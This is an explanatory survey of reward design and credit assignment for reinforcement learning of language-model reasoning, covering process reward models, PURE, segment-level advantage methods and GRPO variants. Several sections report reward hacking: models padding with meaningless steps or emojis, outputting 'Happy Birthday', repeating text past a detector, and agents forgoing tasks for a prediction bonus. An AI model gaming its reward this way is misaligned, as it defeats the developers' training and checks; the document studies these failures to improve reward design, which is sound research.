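Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed the effects of summing step scores a few months before DeepSeek-R1 appeared. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on mathematics questions. A correct answer earned 5 points, and a process reward model added a score of at most 1 for each step. They had labelled the reward model's training data by the lenient rule, with eight continuations per step.

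Responses became much longer and gained many more steps. One response, to a question asking for the tenth term of a sequence, began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97 without containing any mathematics. Its late steps were meaningless fragments that scored only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but they still added to the total, which reached 146.42 points. At 0.13 points each, 39 such fragments add more to the total than a correct answer does. As training went on, some steps shrank to a single word or an emoji.

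Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and pays nothing above it:

$$r'_k=\min(r_k-\eta,\,0).$$

With $\eta=0.8$, the sound solution in the first example loses nothing and the false one loses 0.7. Extra steps can no longer raise the total, though they can still lower it.

Delta pays a step the difference between its own score and the next one's:

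$$r'_k=\begin{cases}r_k-r_{k+1}&k<K-1\\ r_k&k=K-1\\ 0&k=K.\end{cases}$$

Starting from any step before the last, the rewards add up to that step's own score $r_k$. The false step in the example therefore gets a return of 0.1, and most of its neighbours get 0.9, no matter how much text follows.

Delta resembles potential-based shaping but lacks its guarantee. Delta's step rewards add up to the score of the response's first step, which the model writes, whereas shaping terms add up to a constant set by the question. The model can still gain by opening with a sentence that the scorer rates highly, but the gain is at most 1 point, compared with 5 points for a correct answer.

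The table shows percent accuracy on the MATH test set. In greedy decoding the model always takes the most probable token, and in sampling it draws tokens at random.

| Reward | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correct answer only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Plus summed step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Plus normalised step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66 | 27.14 |
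| Plus normalised step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Plus Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Plus Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Plus Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Within one epoch (one pass through the questions), training on summed step scores made the model worse than it was before training. Normalising the scores only delayed the decline, probably because a step that scored above average still added to the total. Gao and colleagues also tried a learned scorer for the whole response, but it did not affect accuracy because the program could already check the answers.

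Clip and Delta prevented the damage but improved scores only slightly. The two were also tested together on five other Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Across all six models, the combination changed scores by −0.42 to +0.86 points with greedy decoding and by +0.41 to +1.84 points with sampling, compared with rewarding only correct answers.

The researchers also tested some simpler fixes on artificial solutions. With a constant penalty per step, adding nonsense steps still raised the total. Dividing the total by the number of steps failed when they repeated the last sentence enough times.

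### Training on the worst step

When researchers use a process reward model to choose among finished responses, they usually rank each response by its worst step. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that training should use the same rule. Their method, PURE, multiplies each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest scores:

$$r^*_i=\frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_j\exp(-r_j/T)}\,r_i.$$

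With their setting of $T=0.1$, the weighted scores in the first example add up to 0.84 for the sound solution and 0.10 for the false one. As $T$ approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its score. Every step up to and including the worst one then has that score as its return, and later steps have a return of zero.

Cheng and colleagues trained a scorer on the human labels in PRM800K, then trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems. They found that the models exploited the scorer in three ways.

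When step scores were summed, models learned to discuss a problem without solving it. In one training example, three steps of preliminary thinking scored well and several of the six solution steps were wrong. Training on the sum made the thinking more likely and the wrong solution steps less likely, so the easiest way for the model to raise its total was to stop after the thinking. Under the minimum rule, every step in the same response became less likely, with the largest drop at the first wrong step.

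An unsuitable baseline led the model to write responses as one very long step. The algorithm subtracted the average step reward of the other responses once for every step, so a response with more steps had more subtracted, even if its total reward was the same. Cheng and colleagues replaced this with a per-token baseline, averaged over the maximum length.

The last hack was to give no solution at all. Models output "Thank you", "Happy Birthday", or nothing. The scorer gave these replies high scores because it processes text from left to right and scores each step without access to what follows. The minimum rule can't fix this, because the only step has a high score, but checking the final answer can.

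On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, summation made training collapse at step 25, even when some problems also had an accuracy reward. By step 80, the average score was about 30%, below the original 39.5%. With the minimum rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks under the minimum rule. In the last column, every problem has the process reward, but only a random tenth (about 800) also have an accuracy reward.

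| Model | Before training | Accuracy reward only | Process reward only | Process reward, 10% with accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Process rewards alone did about as well as accuracy rewards, and runs that used them reached the same MATH-500 accuracy in around 30% of the training steps. Mixing the two rewards worked best on all three models, but its 5-point average gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B depends mostly on one benchmark. Accuracy on AMC 2023 rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, which accounts for 4.5 of the 5 points. The average gain on the other four benchmarks is about 0.6 points. The gains on the other two models are spread more evenly. All the scores come from each run's best checkpoint, which favours runs whose accuracy fluctuates.

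Results from the best checkpoint also leave out what happened later in training. In the Qwen2.5-Math-7B run with process rewards alone, reward hacking began at step 270. The process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw such hacking in every experiment without accuracy rewards. In the main runs, accuracy rewards on the tenth of problems with checked answers prevented it.

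In a further run on Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers doubled the weight of the process rewards, and training collapsed at step 365 despite the accuracy rewards. Long, repetitive responses with correct final answers had begun to appear four steps earlier. The answer check accepted them, and the scorer had never learned to give repetition lower scores. When the researchers stopped rewarding the repetitive responses their detector could find, the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

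### How group normalisation defeats a bounded reward

An independent researcher, Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested a telescoping reward on agents instead of mathematical solutions. Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters acted in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, for up to 50 steps. At every step the agent also predicted simple features of its next observation, such as its location. A program scored the prediction, giving $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1, and paid

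$$r_t=\lambda(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}),\qquad \lambda=0.1.$$

The prediction rewards added up to at most 0.1 over an episode, while completing the task earned 10. Even so, under ordinary GRPO normalisation the prediction reward took over training, and the agents learned to predict perfectly, use all 50 steps and never complete a task. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprise would not simply stay in a dark room.

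The takeover begins in groups where every attempt fails. The task reward is the same for all of them, so it drops out. Let $s_i$ be the sum of the changes in $\Phi$ during attempt $i$, with mean $\bar s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$. If other differences are negligible, the advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{\lambda(s_i-\bar s)}{\lambda\sigma_s}=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}.$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ cancels, so four failed attempts with sums of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34 whether $\lambda$ is 0.1 or 0.001. The agent then learns to seek predictable situations, so it succeeds less often and every attempt fails in more groups.

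Wang's software amplified the reward further. It treated each step as a separate sample and normalised over as many as 200 steps from four attempts, so it never used the small telescoped sum. Individual changes in $\Phi$ could be far from the mean, and advantages reached magnitudes of 5 to 9. When Wang varied $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.1, these magnitudes showed no trend and every run collapsed.

Further runs with the 4-billion-parameter model tested this explanation. The table gives the share of 140 ALFWorld games that each final model completed.

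| Reward | Normalisation | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Task only, mean of three runs | Subtract mean, divide by standard deviation | 44.1% |
| Task and prediction | Subtract mean, divide by standard deviation | 0.7% |
| Task and prediction | The same, without groups in which every attempt failed | 40.7% |
| Task and prediction | Subtract mean only | 52.9% |
| Task only | Subtract mean only | 57.9% |

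Either dropping the failed groups or omitting the division prevented the collapse, which strongly supports the explanation. Without the division, adding the prediction reward brought no measurable benefit. Random rewards with the same variance also lowered success during training, to 23.4%, but did not cause a complete collapse. Complete collapse apparently occurs only when the agent can exploit the amplified signal.

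The potential-based shaping theorem did not cover this reward, because $\Phi$ scored the agent's own predictions and so depended on the policy, and because the difference form had no final deduction. These differences from the theorem's conditions would matter little if the total stayed below 0.1, but the division removed that limit.

Most of Wang's comparisons rest on single runs, and all use Qwen3 models and the same kind of prediction. The algebra also applies to a small process reward added to GRPO in mathematics. If the model always gets a question wrong, lowering the process reward's coefficient would not weaken its effect unless another reward also varied within the group. However, dividing by a standard deviation doesn't always cause a collapse. Cheng and colleagues also ran PURE with a form of GRPO that normalised the accuracy and process rewards separately, and it performed about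 as well as their usual algorithm, which doesn't divide by a standard deviation.

### DeepSeek's case against process reward models

DeepSeek's researchers tried process reward models early in the development of DeepSeek-R1 and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for avoiding learned scorers on reasoning tasks: they risk reward hacking, and retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's report, adds that fine-grained steps are hard to define in general reasoning and that it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. It also quotes the report's claim that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

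Later experiments support that claim for process rewards used alone. PURE's runs without accuracy rewards all ended in hacking, although the minimum rule delayed it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar failure in training a model to write critiques. The process reward measured how closely these critiques matched human ones. When it counted only how many human points the model had covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. A measure that also accounted for unmatched critiques worked for longer, but eventually the model began repeating identical ones. The process reward then rose while the outcome reward fell. In response, the researchers told the judge to check for repeated arguments first.

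Process rewards have helped when training also rewarded correct final answers. PURE's mixture of the two is the clearest example, and the small gains from Clip and Delta also support this. Cheng and colleagues also tested PRIME, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with accuracy rewards and a process reward that needs no step labels. PRIME averaged 48.9%, while Cheng and colleagues' own model, trained on accuracy rewards alone, averaged 48.3%. The two training recipes differed in other ways, so the 0.6-point difference is weak evidence about the process reward's effect.

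*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey, similarly finds that process reward models often beat outcome scorers at choosing among finished responses or guiding a search, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear, and outcome rewards sometimes do better. Liu and colleagues suggest that noisy scores, perhaps from too few step labels, make reward hacking worse. More labels would not remove every weakness, since PURE's scorer was trained on a large set of human labels and still gave high scores to "Happy Birthday".

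## Assigning credit to segments from the final answer

Credit for segments can also come from the final answer, without a process reward model. Some developers sample continuations to label steps for such a model, but these continuations can instead be used directly in the update.

### The value of an unfinished response

Let $s_k$ be the question plus the first $k$ segments of a response. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the value $V(s_k)$ is the chance that a continuation from that point ends correctly. The advantage of segment $k$ is the change it makes to this chance:

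$$A_k=V(s_k)-V(s_{k-1}).$$

Suppose the model writes eight continuations from each of three points in a response.

| Point in the response | Correct continuations | Estimated value | Advantage of the latest segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before segment 1 | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | – |
| After segment 1 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| After segment 2 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | +0.50 |

If segment 1 sets up the wrong equation and segment 2 corrects it, GRPO would still give both the same advantage. With segment-level advantages, if a third segment then ends the response correctly, the value rises from 0.75 to 1 and that segment gets an advantage of +0.25. The three segment advantages add up to 0.5, which is the final reward of 1 minus the starting value of 0.5.

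Eight continuations give only a rough estimate, however. The standard error of a probability $p$ estimated from $n$ continuations is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so the first difference has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{8}+\frac{0.25\times0.75}{8}}\approx0.23,$$

almost as large as the difference itself. If segment 1 had changed nothing and the true value were 0.5 at both points, the two counts would still differ by two or more in 45% of cases. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations. Errors in neighbouring segments are also linked. If the count of 2 was bad luck, segment 1 gets too little credit and segment 2 gets too much.

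These errors average out to zero over a long training run, because the model writes new continuations each time. They are also smaller when the outcome is nearly certain. When the value is 0.95, an estimate from five continuations has a standard error of about 0.10. This may be why *RREDCoT* found that the spread on MATH-500 problems fell below 0.1 after about five continuations.

### Where Segment Policy Optimization cuts and samples

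VinePPO (2024) replaces PPO's critic with sampled value estimates, because its experiments suggested that the critic often estimates the value of partial solutions badly. It splits each solution at line breaks and samples continuations from the end of every step.

*Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sampling but places the boundaries differently. It marks every token to which the model gave a probability below 0.9 as a cutpoint, a place where the response could easily have gone another way. In SPO-chain, the version for short solutions, a segment ends after every five cutpoints, so long predictable passages use few samples.

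One of their examples shows why this can work better than cutting at line breaks. A word problem involves 600 pine trees and 24 maples, and the model writes 600 where the number of maples belongs. The digit 6 is a cutpoint. On the next line the model wrongly uses 24 for the pines, but every token on that line has a probability of at least 0.9. The two numbers were already swapped, so the second error hardly changes the chance of a correct answer. VinePPO would still use samples on that line.

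At each segment boundary, SPO-chain samples nine continuations through to a final answer, uses the fraction that are correct as its estimate of the value there, and discards them. A solution with ten internal boundaries needs 90 continuations that are used only for these estimates.

This would take too much compute for long chains of thought, so a second version, SPO-tree, also trains on the continuations. From one question, the model writes six openings of 600 tokens. It continues each opening in six ways for another 600 tokens, then finishes each of the 36 partial responses in six ways, which gives up to 216 complete responses. The value of a complete response is its reward, and the value of a partial one is the average value of its six continuations. A segment's advantage is its value minus the average value of the six segments that start from the same text.

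Sharing the openings saves tokens, but the saving shrinks as responses get longer. If all 216 responses filled a window of 2,048 tokens, the tree would generate about 208,000 tokens instead of 442,000, a saving of 53%. With a window of 4,096 tokens, the saving would be 26%. The tree also divides long responses coarsely, because everything after the first 1,200 tokens is one segment. In a 4,000-token response, that segment is 70% of the text.

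Both versions apply a segment's advantage only to tokens with a probability below 0.9. Guo and colleagues reason that these tokens cause most of the change in value, since the others follow almost automatically from the text before them.

### Gains on short and long reasoning

Guo and colleagues tested SPO-chain on short solutions by fine-tuning RhoMath, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K and then training it with reinforcement learning. SPO-chain reached 56.7% on the test set, which they describe as 6 to 12 points above PPO and GRPO. The 12-point figure is based on a GRPO score from the VinePPO paper, and the gap to their own GRPO run is 11.0 points.

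Much of that gap comes from the choice of which tokens to update:

| Method | All tokens updated | Only low-probability tokens updated |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| SPO-chain | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Leaving predictable tokens out of the update raises GRPO's accuracy by 7.9 points, even without segment credit. Segment credit adds 9.3 points when the update covers all tokens, but only 3.1 when it leaves out the predictable ones. The gains from the two changes seem to overlap, perhaps because both shift the update towards points where the response could have gone differently. Guo and colleagues suggest that leaving out predictable tokens may also reduce overfitting.

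Segments of two cutpoints worked only slightly better than segments of five, while segments of a hundred did much worse. On GSM8K, SPO-chain beat VinePPO and spent less time generating text. With the larger DeepSeekMath 7B, trained on MATH, the two methods reached similar accuracy, though SPO-chain used fewer segments.

For long reasoning, Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH, first with a window of about 2,000 tokens and then about 4,000. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 for three window sizes at test time.

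| Test window | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 tokens | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 tokens | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

With the 32,000-token window, SPO-tree's advantage over GRPO is 0.8 points, or four problems out of 500. On AIME 2024, the two methods solved the same number of problems at both longer windows. SPO-tree therefore seems mainly to have trained the model to finish sooner, which matters most when the window is short. DeepScaleR was trained with GRPO from the same starting model, but on more data and with windows of up to 24,000 tokens. It shows the opposite pattern, scoring 87.8% with the longest test window and 53.8% with the shortest.

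The GRPO run in this comparison updated all tokens, so the comparison again does not separate the effect of segment credit from that of the restricted update. Training took moderate compute for models of this size, and each run fit on one A100 GPU. With a 2,000-token window, SPO-tree stayed ahead of GRPO at equal running time. Guo and colleagues did not train with windows above 4,000 tokens.

### Relying on a critic only at boundaries

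A critic can estimate the value at every token without sampling any continuations. Its errors matter because of how PPO usually combines the estimates. Let $V(s_t)$ now be the critic's estimate before token $t$, with the final reward taking its place at the end of the response. The advantage is

$$A_t=\delta_t+\lambda A_{t+1},\qquad \delta_t=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how fast later changes lose weight. At $\lambda=1$, the intermediate estimates cancel and leave the final reward minus $V(s_t)$, which is unbiased but noisy. A lower $\lambda$ reduces the noise but makes the advantage depend on the critic's estimates at all later tokens.

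*Segmental Advantage Estimation* (SAE; Gong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) applies $\lambda$ only where a new segment begins and uses 1 everywhere else. A new segment begins at any token with a probability below 0.2. With this rule, the value estimates inside later segments cancel, so each token's advantage depends on the estimates at later boundaries and on the estimate at its own position, which still serves as the baseline.

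The difference is large in long responses. Suppose $\lambda=0.99$ and the answer comes 1,000 tokens later. The usual formula gives the last change in value a weight of less than 0.01%. If only 50 of those tokens begin a new segment, the segmented formula gives it a weight of 61%.

Gong and colleagues also derive a limit on the bias of the first token's advantage. They assume that all segments have the same length $M$ and that the critic's error can grow exponentially with the distance from the end of the response. For a response of length $T$,

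$$|\text{bias}|\le \alpha e^{T/\beta}\left[1+\frac{1-\lambda}{e^{M/\beta}-\lambda}\right],$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the size and growth of the error. Longer segments shrink the second term in the brackets. The first term comes from the baseline, where an error doesn't change the expected update. But equal-length segments failed to improve sample efficiency in the researchers' preliminary experiments. Where the boundaries fall evidently matters, and the formula doesn't capture that.

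They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 17,000 mathematics problems, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. The adaptive setting in the table moves $\lambda$ closer to 1 for longer responses.

| Benchmark | GRPO | PPO, $\lambda=1$ | PPO, adaptive $\lambda$ | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 35.4% | 34.8% | 35.4% | 38.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 27.5% | 29.2% | 25.4% | 30.2% |
| AMC | 74.1% | 74.9% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
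| BeyondAIME | 15.3% | 16.3% | 16.3% | 17.6% |
| Average | 38.1% | 38.8% | 38.9% | 41.0% |

GRPO became unstable after about 400 steps, so its scores come from that point, while the others come from step 600. SAE also outperformed GRPO and PPO with $\lambda=1$ with models of 4 and 14 billion parameters, and on code and science questions with 4-billion-parameter models.

To check the advantage estimates, Gong and colleagues sampled 32 continuations at both ends of randomly chosen segments. SAE's estimates correlated with the resulting differences more closely than those of any other method they tested, which supports their explanation for the gains. SAE is also easy to add to PPO, since it changes only the value of $\lambda$ at each token, but unlike GRPO it still needs a critic.

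### Dividing the final reward into shares

After each segment, *RREDCoT* computes the probability that the model assigns to the reference answer, as *Stepwise Penalization* does, and adds the probability of a worked solution from the dataset. Changes in this sum determine each segment's share of the response's advantage. The method uses no sampled continuations or critic.

A program first splits the text into segments at generic markers such as line breaks. It then repeatedly merges the two neighbouring segments with the lowest combined entropy until a chosen number remains. Using both markers and entropy is meant to avoid the false boundaries that entropy alone can produce.

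*RREDCoT* converts changes in the answer's probability into shares of credit in two ways. One divides each change by the sum of the absolute values of all the changes, which allows negative shares. The other applies a softmax to the changes in log-probability, which makes every share positive.

| Segment | Probability of the answer afterwards | Signed share | Softmax share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
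| 2 | 0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

In a correct response, signed shares discourage the detour in segment 2, whereas softmax shares still encourage it slightly. Softmax shares always add up to 1, which *RREDCoT* requires for its guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The signed shares here add up to only 0.64. Signed shares also need care when a response has a negative advantage, because multiplying that advantage by a negative share would reward the segment that made the response worse.

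The estimates are also biased, because they are too low when a response uses sound reasoning that differs from the worked solution. If a problem has several very different solutions, the differences between estimates could even be meaningless.

Reading the probabilities takes much less computing time than sampling. *RREDCoT* compared the two on one response to each MATH-500 problem. With up to 40 segments per response and 20 continuations from each boundary, sampling took about 80 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor), while the probability readings took about 0.3. Sampling shorter continuations would take less time, but many would be cut off before reaching the right answer.

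In training, *RREDCoT* needed 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as GRPO. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 after 500 steps with responses of up to 25,000 tokens, using signed shares.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.2% | 85.0% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.9% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| AIME 2026 | 26.7% | 44.2% | 47.5% |
| Minerva | 90.6% | 91.5% | 93.5% |
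| MATH-500 | 78.1% | 80.4% | 82.3% |

*RREDCoT* scores 2.3 points higher than GRPO on average but takes more compute to train. GRPO used twice the learning rate of *RREDCoT* because it had done worse at the lower rate. In a small test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with softmax shares scored higher than a published GRPO model on three benchmarks and lower on two.

### From a step score to single tokens

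Some methods assign credit to individual tokens. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents P2T, which spreads the scores of an existing process reward model over the tokens of each step, then adds the result to GRPO's ordinary advantage. This doesn't require training a new scorer, but the token credit is not derived from the final answer.

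The influence of a token is the change in the step's score $R$ when a neutral padding token takes its place. Testing every token separately would require one run of the scorer per token. Wu and colleagues therefore approximate the influence from the gradient:

$$I_i\approx\nabla_{e_i}R\cdot(e_i-e_\varnothing),$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of the token, the list of numbers that represents it inside the scorer, and $e_\varnothing$ is the embedding of the padding token. One forward and one backward pass give the influence of all tokens at once. If $w_i$ is a token's share of the total absolute influence in its step, its reward is

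$$R_i=R\,(1+0.5\,w_i).$$

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average over seven mathematics benchmarks was 48.0% with GRPO, 50.6% when every token also received its step's score, and 53.8% with P2T. Spreading the scores within steps accounts for 3.2 of the 5.8 points gained, which is surprisingly large for a small change to the reward. The shares in a step add up to 1, so in a step of 100 tokens the average token's reward changes by only 0.5%. The comparison gives only one figure per setting, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain would appear in repeated runs.

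The result also depends on the scorer. With two other process reward models, the average fell to 52.4% and 50.0%. Using an end-of-turn marker instead of the padding token lowered the average to 50.3%, below the result for plain step scores.

Some token-level methods start from the final answer. Wu and colleagues describe one, T-SPMO, which compares the average reward of responses that share an opening with the average reward of those that also share the next token.

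### Accuracy, cost and bias compared

No single experiment has compared these methods, and their models, data and baselines differ, so the gains in the table cannot be used to rank them.

| Method | Added cost compared with GRPO | Main source of error | Gain over GRPO, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO-chain | Nine discarded continuations per boundary | Random error, no bias from a learned scorer | 11.0 on GSM8K (1.1B model) |
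| SPO-tree | Up to 216 responses per question, all usable for training | Random error, coarse segments | 11.6, 7.6 and 0.8 on MATH-500 as the test window grows (1.5B) |
| SAE | A critic | The critic's errors at boundaries | 2.9 over four benchmarks (8B) |
| RREDCoT | 50% to 100% more computation | Solutions unlike the reference | 2.3 over five benchmarks (4B) |
| P2T | A step scorer, with one forward and one backward pass | The scorer's errors | 5.8 over seven benchmarks (7B) |

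Sampling gives the most reliable value estimates and is practical when solutions are short. For responses of tens of thousands of tokens, only the estimates that need less compute allow many segments. Sampling several answers after the thinking part has ended takes much less compute, but it does not show which part of the thinking helped.

### Exploitation and faulty answer checks

A model has fewer ways to exploit sampled values than a trained step scorer. PURE's scorer gave "Happy Birthday" a high score, but a response that ends there has a value of zero because it contains no correct answer. Padding doesn't raise the total credit either, because the segment advantages telescope. Sampling may give a segment too much credit by chance, but new samples are unlikely to repeat the error, whereas a trained scorer can make the same mistake every time and the model can learn to rely on it.

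The methods that need less compute offer less protection against reward hacking. A critic can make systematic errors, although it keeps learning from actual results. With softmax shares, *RREDCoT* can credit a segment that states the answer without deriving it, but only by taking credit from other segments in the same response. P2T has all the weaknesses of its step scorer, although the accuracy reward helps counter them. These arguments are based mostly on how the methods calculate credit, because their experiments compare accuracy and do not test directly for reward hacking.

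A faulty answer check causes errors in every method that derives credit from the final answer. Suppose a dataset lists 177 as the answer to 12 × 15 + 7, which is actually 187. A response that computes 12 × 15 as 170 is then more likely to match, so the wrong step gets a positive advantage and the correct product, 180, gets a negative one. GRPO would reward the whole response for the wrong answer, while segment credit concentrates the reward on the mistake.

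Wrong reference answers are common enough to matter. *RREDCoT* reports an error rate of 15 (presumably percent) in the open-rs dataset of mathematics problems. Nearly all the reference answers were wrong for problems that looked easy but were labeled "Hard" and had no worked solution. The paper kept only problems with a worked solution. Mistakes in extracting the answer from a response also add noise. Even an accurate check accepts a correct answer that follows from unsound reasoning, so a false step gets credit if it tends to lead to the correct answer. Sampling more continuations would not help in any of these cases, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the chance of passing the check.

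## Treating the thinking part and the answer part differently

A program can find the end of the thinking part exactly, because the model writes a closing tag there, but it has to guess where each reasoning step ends. Developers can use the closing tag as a boundary for rewards, either scoring the text on only one side of it or giving each side its own advantage.

The second option needs a mask, a list with one entry for each token. If the closing tag is at position $b$, the mask and the resulting advantage of token $t$ are

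$$m_t=\begin{cases}1&t\le b\\0&t>b\end{cases},\qquad A_t=m_t\,A_{\text{thinking}}+(1-m_t)\,A_{\text{answer}}.$$

The tag itself counts as thinking here. A response that reaches the maximum length before closing its thinking part has no answer part, so all its tokens get the thinking advantage.

Suppose a model works out 12 × 15 + 7 correctly in its thinking part and then writes 178 instead of 187 in the answer part. With one reward per response, GRPO penalises the correct reasoning as much as the wrong answer. A mask can limit the penalty to the answer part, but the thinking part then needs its own score, and the usual check applies only to the final answer.

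### Several answers from one thinking part

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO*, get this score by sampling. Their method, GRPO-MA (for "multi-answer"), samples $K$ thinking parts for a question and then $M$ answers from each. It resembles the methods that sample continuations from segment boundaries, except that it branches at a single point. If $R_{i,j}$ is the reward for answer $j$ from thinking part $i$, the value of the thinking part and the two advantages are

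$$V_i=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}R_{i,j},\qquad A_{\text{thinking},i}=\frac{V_i-\operatorname{mean}(V)}{\operatorname{std}(V)},\qquad A_{\text{answer},i,j}=\frac{R_{i,j}-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}.$$

The method normalises the values over the $K$ thinking parts and the rewards over all $KM$ answers. Here is an example with four of each.

| Thinking part | Correct answers | Value | Advantage of the thinking part |
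|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | +1.26 |
| 2 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | +0.63 |
| 3 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | −0.63 |
| 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.00 | −1.26 |

Half of the 16 answers are correct, so each correct answer gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. The one wrong answer from thinking part 2 becomes less likely, while the thinking that led to it becomes more likely.

Extra answers also make it less likely that luck decides which thinking part looks better. If thinking parts 2 and 3 have true success rates of 75% and 25%, one answer from each ranks them correctly 56% of the time, ties them 38% and reverses them 6%. With four answers each, the ranking is correct 89% of the time.

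Wang and colleagues derive an approximate formula for this noise. When $K$ is large, the variance of a thinking part's advantage approaches

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{M\,\sigma_\pi^2},$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the reward among answers from that thinking part, and $\sigma_\pi^2$ is the variance of the true values between thinking parts. Sampling more thinking parts can't bring the noise below this level, but doubling $M$ halves the variance. With the spread of values in the table, the standard error for thinking part 2 is about 1.10 with one answer and 0.55 with four, compared with an advantage of 0.63.

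Wang and colleagues conclude that branching may be necessary for accurate advantages when there is no critic. But this limit applies only to the advantage of a single thinking part. An update averages over all the thinking parts in a group, so sampling more of them still makes the update less noisy.

GRPO-MA also changes how much each token counts. It averages over the tokens of the thinking part and of the answer part separately and gives the two averages equal weight. With 2,000 thinking tokens, 20 answer tokens and four answers per thinking part, one answer token counts 25 times as much as one thinking token. In the original GRPO objective, the two would count the same.

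Wang and colleagues trained the image-and-text model Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct separately on each kind of task. The table gives accuracy in percent and, in the last row, the time per training step in mathematics.

| Test | 4 thinking parts, 1 answer each | 16 thinking parts, 1 answer each | 4 thinking parts, 4 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| GSM8K | 62.5 | 65.1 | 70.6 |
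| HumanEval (code) | 56.1 | 57.8 | 58.7 |
| Object detection | 65.1 | 69.0 | 69.7 |
| Seconds per step | 111 | 225 | 133 |

The settings in the last two columns use the same number of final answers. Their scores differ by less than a point except on GSM8K, so the main benefit of branching is that each step takes about 40% less time than sampling 16 complete responses. On the text-only Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the three settings scored 17.5%, 17.9% and 18.1% in mathematics, which is too close to rank them with confidence. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the extra answers from that of the changed token weights.

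The gain was much larger in a simulated robot task where successes were rare. The success rate rose from 10.8% with one answer per thinking part to 31.4% with four, and from 3.9% to 16.0% on unseen cases. With sixteen answers and no thinking, the rate was 10.6%, so extra answers alone were not enough.

Branching at this boundary is useful only if the answer can still vary. If the thinking part already states the final number, four answers sampled after it will mostly repeat that number. For mathematics, the researchers used a template with an analysis, a derivation and an answer, and branched after the analysis so that the model could still make mistakes in the derivation. With the analysis fixed, the reward's variance averaged 38.5% of its maximum, which occurs when the chance of success is 50%.

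### Scoring each thinking segment of a spoken reply

A response can also switch between thinking and answering several times. In *Thinking-while-speaking*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained InterRS, a speech model that thinks silently while the user listens to the previous part of its reply. A thinking segment that is too long leaves a pause in the speech, so the length of each segment matters as well as the total.

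If thinking segment $i$ has $L_i$ words, its score is

$$r_i=\max\left(0,\;1-\left(\frac{L_i-L_{\text{target}}}{L_{\text{target}}/2}\right)^2\right),$$

and the reward is the average over all segments, or zero if the response breaks the required alternation. With a target of 20 words, a segment of 20 words scores 1, one of 25 scores 0.75, and one of 30 scores 0. Two segments of 20 words average 1, while segments of 10 and 30 words average 0, although both responses contain 40 words of thinking. The formula penalises short segments too, so on an easy question the model may have to pad its thinking to earn the full score.

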